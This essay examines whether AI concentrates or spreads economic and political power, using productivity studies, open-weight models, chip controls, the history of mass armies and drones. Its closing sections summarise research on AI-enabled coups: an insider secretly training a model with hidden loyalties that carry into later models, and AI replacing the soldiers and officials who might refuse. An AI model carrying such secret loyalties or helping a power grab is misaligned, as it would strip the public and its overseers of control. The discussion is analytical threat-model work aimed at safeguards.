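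Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents solved 34% more, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. If a novice had been solving two problems an hour and an expert three, the novice would now solve about 2.7.

An outside AI company had trained the assistant on the employer's past chats and taught it to favour the replies of the best agents. Novices could therefore use some of what those agents knew without spending months learning it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software companies, notes that less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones.

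AI can also hinder experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customer service agents who had AI replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, but the tool seemed to disrupt the work of the top performers. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

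That disadvantage may not have lasted. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, it found signs that AI now saved the programmers time. It could not measure the effect well, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Early tools may help mainly novices, and better ones may help experts too.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI on a more open-ended job. In a five-month experiment, they randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners to receive either an ordinary business guide or a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp.

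On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who started out doing badly did nearly 10% worse with AI, while those who started out doing well may have gained over 15%. If one business earned $100 a month and another $200, those changes would leave them with about $90 and $230, and widen the gap between them from $100 to about $140.

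The first version of the paper suggested that the weaker owners had asked the assistant about harder problems. The journal version found no difference in the questions or the advice, but the owners differed in which advice they followed. An owner who knows the shop's costs, for example, can see that a suggested price cut would lose money. In a later discussion of the study, the Harvard Business School AI Institute says that someone who gets five ideas from AI and picks the wrong one may be worse off than without AI.

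A support agent usually answers questions that someone has already answered well, whereas a shopkeeper has to work out what to ask. AI therefore seems to narrow gaps in performance when it can supply a good answer, and to widen them when the user has to judge the answer. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and a newer one that could read a shop's accounts might give the weaker owners fewer bad ideas to choose from.

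### Why novices may still lose

Workers can become more equal to one another and still lose power to their employer. If an AI assistant helps each support agent solve 14% more problems an hour, 88 agents can do the work of 100. The employer decides whether to serve more customers or hire fewer people. It also keeps the assistant when an agent leaves, so its best agents become easier to replace.

In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such effects in records from the American payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to other jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. Technology companies were also hiring less after a boom, which may explain part of the decline, but the decline remained after the economists controlled for changes that affected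 whole firms.

Employers may hire fewer novices even though AI helps novices most, because an experienced worker with an AI assistant may no longer need a junior colleague.

### Are amateur programmers like longbowmen?

AI has done more to let amateurs do professional work in programming than in any other job. *Vibecoding* means describing a program to an AI model and using the code it writes, often without reading it. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Longbow Moment*, the writer Ivo Velitchkov compares vibecoders to English longbowmen and professional programmers to knights.

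Velitchkov gives two main reasons. First, archers were amateurs, and the law made their hobby compulsory in 1363. Vibecoding also began as a hobby but now seems compulsory for anyone who wants to keep up. Second, archers shot so many arrows that enough hit to matter, even though most missed. A vibecoder can similarly try many flawed versions of a program until one works.

The comparison between vibecoders and longbow archers fails because the two need different amounts of training. A strong archer needed years of practice, although Velitchkov says that archers could use their weapon with little. The archers at Crécy fought 17 years before the 1363 archery law, and the king paid them wages. A vibecoder is more like a recruit with an arquebus, who could learn to shoot in a few weeks.

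Unlike shooting more arrows, producing more versions of a program helps only if someone can tell which ones work. Suppose each version has a one in five chance of working properly. Ten versions give an 89% chance that at least one works, and a programmer who can test them all will probably find it. Someone who can't, and picks one at random, still has only a one in five chance. A bad program can also do more harm than a missed arrow, which cost the archer less than a penny, because it may expose customers' data for years.

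This matters less for a game or a private app, because the user soon notices if it doesn't work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks that in November 2025 AI coding tools became reliable enough for software engineers to use every day, and that vibecoded computer games reached a similar turning point in October 2026. By his dates, professionals had a useful tool for about eleven months before it became good at making games.

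English knights gained from the longbow mainly by hiring archers, but a professional programmer can use the same AI as an amateur. According to the wiki page, senior programmers who vibecode get even better results. An archer also owned his bow, whereas most vibecoders rent their AI from a company that can raise the price or close their accounts.

Many people may not want to make software even if they can. Willison quotes a writer who argued in January 2026 that most people's problems are not "software-shaped" and that people rarely notice the ones that are. He also quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who decided in April, after five months, that he would rather buy better and cheaper software from professionals who used AI.

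The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. Contrary to expectations, this has not made software engineers obsolete or let everyone build their own programs instead of buying them. Teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited. So far, vibecoding has given amateurs the ability to make programs, but it has not taken much power from professionals.

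### Free models for start-ups and giants

A start-up can now build on a good AI model without paying to train one. Anysphere, founded in 2022, makes the programming tool Cursor and built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

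The Chinese model helped Anysphere compete with the much richer OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell coding tools. By July 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX was due to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, according to a CNBC report on Slashdot. Anysphere's founders did extremely well, but once a large company buys a successful new firm, that firm no longer narrows the gap between small firms and large ones.

Large companies use free models too. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. They found that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

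Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS reports that neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so such use does not appear in sales figures.

These models may not stay free. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and relying on support from state funds, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but it may have to pay for the next one. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but it would need six months to replace one that is part of a larger system.

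The two Republican chairmen behind the report want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have reason to stress the danger of dependence. But the six-month figure comes from DoorDash, and any supplier of an important model, Chinese or not, would have similar bargaining power.

### What still favours large firms

Adopting a free model still costs money, and a large company can spread that cost over more customers. Suppose a company spends $200,000 to build and test an AI assistant that saves $0.50 each time it answers a customer. If the assistant answers 80,000 times a day, it saves $40,000 a day and the company recovers its spending in five days. A hotel whose assistant answers 80 times a day would save $40 a day and take nearly 14 years to recover the same amount.

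The hotel would do better to rent an assistant from a software company that has already paid to build it. If the rent were $300 a month, the hotel would save about $1,200 a month and keep about $900 after paying the rent. Small firms can therefore gain from cheap AI without building anything, but many will depend on the same few suppliers.

European figures show how far small firms lag. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies whether they use any AI technology.

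| Employees | Firms using AI, 2024 | Firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 11% | 17% |
| 50–249 | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% |

Small firms are catching up in relative terms. Large firms were 3.7 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2024 and 3.2 times as likely in 2025. But the gap between their rates of use grew from 30 percentage points to 38. The survey may also understate the large firms' advantage, because it counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that uses it everywhere.

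Incumbents also have customers and records that new competitors lack. A new travel company can download and run the same Qwen model as Airbnb, but it has no records of millions of stays to adapt the model with, and no existing guests to use it. If both companies have equally good AI, travellers will choose between them for other reasons, most of which favour Airbnb.

For companies that develop AI, chips are the largest obstacle. *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with the chip analyst, describes a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing power within a few years. They earn more from each chip, so they can outbid everyone else. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a company that earns $3 an hour from it can keep expanding, while one that earns $1.50 loses money on every chip it adds.

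High rents would also affect firms that use open-weight models, since they need chips to run them. The forecast could be wrong if chipmakers expand production quickly or if customers are satisfied with models that need few chips. On present evidence, cheap AI makes it much easier to start a software company but somewhat harder to keep it independent of the firms that supply its models and chips.

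### Ding's case for wide adoption

Countries face a similar choice between leading in AI and using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide use matters more. He focuses on *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use.

Ding thinks a general-purpose technology does little for the whole economy until thousands of ordinary firms have learned to use it. That takes decades and large numbers of competent engineers, most of whom will never invent anything. He therefore disagrees with the many writers on great powers who hold that a country rises by dominating an important new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up.

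Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. France had excellent scientists, but Britain led the first revolution, partly because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many kinds of manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan's success in electronics led many Americans to expect it to overtake them. It never did, and Ding points out that American firms outside electronics made wider use of computers than Japanese firms did.

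A country with worse AI can gain more productivity than the leader if it uses AI more widely. Suppose country A has the best AI, which makes a firm 20% more productive, but only a tenth of its economy uses it. Country B's AI adds only 10%, but half its economy uses it. Productivity rises 2% in A and 5% in B.

Three cases are too few to establish whether Ding's theory is right, and each country differed from its rivals in many ways besides its engineers. The United States, for example, also had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources. The theory explains long-run economic growth better than it explains who would win a war in the near future.

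China's open-weight models could spread AI through its own economy and others. Michael Kuiken, the vice-chair of an American commission on China, told Reuters that this kind of advantage "over time compounds itself", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The head of the German manufacturer Siemens said he saw no disadvantages in using Chinese models. But free models do not supply the engineers Ding considers essential. He has also argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them at home.

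### Control of chips

Supporters of American export controls think the United States can keep its lead in AI by limiting its rivals' access to chips. A country with few chips cannot train the best models or run good ones for many people. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that Chinese companies know they lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly with American developers.

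Computing power is distributed extremely unequally between countries. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Its list covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could differ, but almost every other country clearly has very little.

Yet limited access to chips has not kept Chinese developers far behind. Zhipu is on a US trade blacklist. Even so, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. The committee also says that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, chip controls are less effective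 when the leader also sells access to its models.

The United States has more computing power than any other country, but Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world. The figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore, two small, rich countries. These percentages count a person who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as an engineer who uses AI all day, so they are only a rough guide to what AI does for an economy.

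People in poor countries use AI less, by both Microsoft's and Anthropic's measures. Microsoft found that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI, compared with 14% in the "Global South", and that the gap had widened by almost one percentage point in six months. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to use Claude 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Claude was not on sale in China, and people in poor countries may prefer free models, so the true difference in AI use could be smaller.

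The arguments about adoption and chips overlap. To use railways, a country had to lay its own track, but it can use AI on chips abroad as long as their owner allows it. Wide adoption could therefore make a poor country richer but also more vulnerable to a foreign government's threat to cut it off. Running an open-weight model on local chips would reduce that risk, though the model would be a few months older.

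### Will organisation or capability set the pace?

The value of a lead in AI depends on how quickly the best models can change an economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will take much longer to adapt. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to make such processes faster, and do not assume that a more capable model will do so by itself.

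Their view fits with Ding's, and with Horowitz's theory that armies must reorganise to use a new weapon well. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed the world enormously but gradually. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which it has advanced very fast. When AI agents tried to do original research on AI, expert reviewers rejected their papers.

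*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the earlier essay, says that essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that it underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects those systems to then speed up progress so much that, by 2030, AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

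If Patel is right, slow organisations may matter much less. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new company could start with AI in nearly every job and have no old routines to change. In the example of countries A and B, suppose A's AI became good enough to triple output in the tenth of the economy that used it. A's total output would rise 20%, four times as much as B's, even though B had adopted AI far more widely. A new company would still need permits, customers and factories, which even an expert AI could not obtain quickly.

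Patel doesn't think today's models can do most office jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they are less productive because they still lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on AI research being a special case, where AI can advance quickly because it can check many of its own results.

There is some evidence for this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show that change will be slower and smaller than people like Patel expect, not that it will go in a different direction.

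Informed people still disagree widely about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of work was 2040, which would leave plenty of time for differences in adoption to matter.

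Kapoor and colleagues have the better evidence about the wider economy, where companies that let AI write nearly all their code have so far become only moderately faster. Patel's case is stronger for the AI companies, which have more chips than anyone else and can reorganise around their own models long before a hospital does. The United States could therefore gain a large advantage in AI research and weapons design while most firms, in America and elsewhere, were still learning to use older models.

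## Political power when war and work need fewer people

Orwell thought common people gain power when they can afford the weapons that win wars. A rival theory holds that they gain it when rulers need large numbers of them, whatever the weapons cost. The longbow fits both theories, because bows were cheap and English kings needed thousands of trained subjects to shoot them. The First World War is a better test, because no commoner could afford heavy artillery but governments needed millions of men to fight alongside it. Ordinary people should have lost power in that war if Orwell was right, and gained some if the rival theory is right.

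### The military participation ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski set out the best-known version of the rival theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His *military participation ratio* is the proportion of a population that serves in its armed forces. Andreski predicted that a high ratio would reduce inequality and a low one would increase it. Where a few specialists do all the fighting, they can take what they want from everyone else. A ruler who needs most of the country's men to fight has to keep them willing, and if he fails, they have the weapons and training to resist him.

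Andreski thought large armies would sometimes fail to free people. *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a Liberty and Power blog post about the book, quotes his forecast that better transport and the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed civilians would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the whole world. He wrote this when the great powers still conscripted millions.

### Why armies grew and then shrank

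Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured a ratio very close to Andreski's for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They divided the size of each power's forces by its population in every year of war for which they had figures, 443 cases in all.

| Century | Average size of forces in wartime | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
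| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They attribute the growth mainly to railways. Earlier armies fed themselves largely from the land they marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. After 1859, when France made the first major use of trains in a war, wartime forces were on average 2 million larger, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference. Orwell's rule leaves out the effect of railways, which let governments feed more riflemen without changing the price of a rifle.

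The share fell by 2 percentage points after 1970, as effective cruise missiles became available. Onorato and colleagues think precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. The evidence for this is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and acquired nuclear weapons and other new technology in the same decades.

### Taxes on the rich

If mass armies gave ordinary people power, those people should have gained something in return for their service. In *Taxation as Compensation*, the legal scholar Hemel cites figures from Scheve and Stasavage, whose book he reviewed. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In countries that did not, it rose from 10% to 17%. The increase was 52 percentage points larger in the countries that mobilised.

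*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compared 20 countries over two centuries. Mass mobilisation added about 15–17 percentage points to the top income tax rate, while giving all men the vote had no clear effect. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, by the same authors, found much the same for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. Taxes rose more for the rich than for others. In Britain, they took 8% of a £50,000 income in 1913 and 51% in 1918, while their share of a £100 income rose only from 5% to 10%.

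Scheve and Stasavage think this happened because people found it fair to tax the rich heavily once the government had conscripted the poor. Hemel suggests that the poor may instead have had more bargaining power, because governments needed them as soldiers. Neither explanation easily accounts for how long the high tax rates lasted. The top American tax rate stayed above 90% for about a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as more troops went to Vietnam.

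Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, matched 839,626 British war dead to their home addresses and found evidence that fairness mattered to voters. Left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935 for each extra percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who had died. MPs from the hardest-hit places, including Conservatives, were also more likely to vote for taxing the rich. The government no longer needed mass conscription by then, so voters seem to have acted on a grievance rather than a threat to stop fighting. War debt may also have raised taxes. War deaths did not always help the left, since Tchaouchev cites a study that linked them to votes for the extreme right in Germany.

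The size of the effect also varied by country. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports much smaller tax increases where war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments wanted investors to rebuild. Scheve and Stasavage disagree, pointing out that France suffered heavy destruction but raised its taxes as much as Britain and the United States did.

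### Votes for soldiers

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether conscription led governments to give more men the vote. They examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still could not vote. Governments extended the vote to more men in 47 of them. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war.

There are two common explanations for a link between conscription and extending the vote. Governments may offer the vote in return for service, or they may fear that armed conscripts will revolt. A revolt is most likely just after a war, when the troops come home, and fear of one should also lead to other reforms, such as making the government answerable to parliament. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and these wider reforms, which favours the first explanation. But with only 47 extensions of the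 vote, a few countries could have a large influence on the result.

Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) offers a theory of why soldiers might want votes rather than money. A conscript can fight half-heartedly, so a government has to give him a reason to try. It can promise to share out wealth after the war, but he may doubt that it will keep its word once the danger has passed. A vote lets him help enforce the promise.

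### Mass armies under dictators

Many rulers have raised mass armies without giving their soldiers much in return. Tsarist Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, and Communist China did so in 1953. Stalin put about 34 million people into uniform during the Second World War and never faced a competitive election.

Scheve and Stasavage's tax figures show a similar difference. In one of their models, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by only 1 point in other countries. A second model showed a smaller and less certain difference. People whom a ruler needs may therefore gain much more if they already have some way to press their demands. The political sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rights *convertibility*, and treats Andreski's ratio as only one of five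 things that affect it.

War can also weaken democracy. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, studied all conflicts since 1948 and found that democracy declined for nearly a decade after a conflict began and did not recover. The decline appeared only in certain kinds of conflict, such as civil wars and wars that the government won. Few of these wars needed armies like those of 1914, so the finding is little evidence for or against Andreski's ratio, but it shows that governments can use a war to take rights away.

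Even a dictator's soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In early 1917 the garrison of Petrograd, then Russia's capital, joined the crowds it had been ordered to shoot, and the tsar abdicated within days. The Bolsheviks took power later that year and soon conscripted millions into their own army.

Ordinary people have kept the vote as armies have shrunk. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and still holds elections. Its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 37% now, but lower taxes had many other supporters and causes. On this evidence, mass armies helped people win rights, particularly where they already had some, but people could keep those rights after the armies shrank.

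### Noah Smith on the end of the infantryman

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this kind of reasoning to drones in 2013, and defended his forecast in 2025 in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*. He argued that guns made ordinary people important in war because a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman off his horse. But soldiers become more expensive as wages rise and society values each life more, while machines become cheaper. He expected drones that fly and choose targets by themselves to eventually cost less than infantry, so that armies would need more capital and fewer people.

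Smith warned in his original article that robot armies would let a few people do as they liked to everyone else, and that their rule, unlike Stalin's or Mao's, would not depend on public opinion.

Smith's argument reverses Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people. Orwell would have called a $400 drone a democratic weapon, but if it needs no pilot, a government can buy a million without persuading anyone to fight. Rebels could buy some too, but they would give up their one advantage, their greater numbers.

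### The people drone war still needs

So far, drones have not made armies small. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers. If about 30 million people lived in the territory it controlled, soldiers made up 2.9% of them, not far below the twentieth-century average for great powers at war.

The Noahpinion post accepts that a shortage of skilled human operators limits how many drones an army can fly at once. It also quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that drone operators and supply troops now make up a larger share of Ukraine's casualties, and that ground robots take more skill and training to use.

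Replacing drone pilots with machines would save relatively few people. Ukraine's estimated output of small attack drones for 2026 is about 23,000 a day. If a crew of three launched ten a day, about 7,000 people could fly them all. Most of the army does other work, such as holding positions, moving supplies and repairing equipment. Machines would have to do much of that work too before a government could manage with a small army, and factories would still need workers to build the machines.

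The Ukrainian public has also kept some power over its government. In July 2025 parliament passed a law that weakened the independence of two anti-corruption agencies. Thousands of people, including some soldiers, protested, and parliament reversed the law nine days later. The European Union, which helps pay for Ukraine's defence, had objected too, so the protesters may not have succeeded alone.

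A small group of specialists can have great bargaining power if nobody can replace them, as the gunmakers of Valtrompia did with Venice. But they may use that power only for themselves. A ruler can also pay 7,000 people very well and choose them for their loyalty, which is much harder to do with 880,000.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument from soldiers to officials and workers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators, they point out, need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Advanced AI could remove that need. Their case depends on roughly five premises:

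1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally now needs many people to cooperate.
2. Enough of those people refuse, or warn others, to defeat many attempts.
3. AI will become able to do much of their work.
4. A few people could control the AI that does it.
5. Nobody else could stop them in time.

History supports the first two. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down martial law within hours.

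AI could make a coup easier even if it replaced only some of the people needed to carry one out. Suppose each person who joins a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people might gain control. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could build the same loyalty into later models it helped develop. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

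### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues propose a safeguard for each danger. Developers and governments should require AI to obey the law rather than one leader, and to refuse to help with a coup. Outside experts should check models and their training for secret loyalties, and companies should secure them against tampering by their own senior staff. Several groups should have access to the most powerful AI so that, for example, a legislature or a court could use it to monitor the executive.

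These safeguards have drawbacks. A military cannot easily rely on weapons that might refuse a lawful order in an emergency, and somebody has to decide what counts as lawful. A leader who controls the courts might be able to change the law first. Sharing powerful AI more widely also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it. A legislature could reduce that risk by using a model on secure computers without receiving a copy.

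### Would it work?

The third premise is the most doubtful in the near future. A model can write orders and analyse intelligence, but it cannot guard a building or arrest a minister without machines that few armies have. It also runs in data centres that need staff, electricity and repairs, and the people who run and supply them could refuse to help. But there are far fewer of these people than a country's soldiers and officials, and a new ruler might replace them once in power.

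The fifth premise is also uncertain, because a plotter's opponents would probably have good AI as well. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, and several companies are close to the lead. This offers less protection if a company has a much better unreleased model. It also offers less protection if the plotter already commands the army, because a head of state can order thousands of drones, while a rival company has only the software.

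Another objection is that soldiers' consciences were never a very good safeguard. Stalin's soldiers obeyed him, and Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. If so, a country might lose little by replacing soldiers with AI. AI that reliably refused illegal orders could be harder to turn against the public than a frightened young soldier. But soldiers decide separately, so some may refuse when others obey. If an army runs a single model, anyone who secretly changes it controls every copy.
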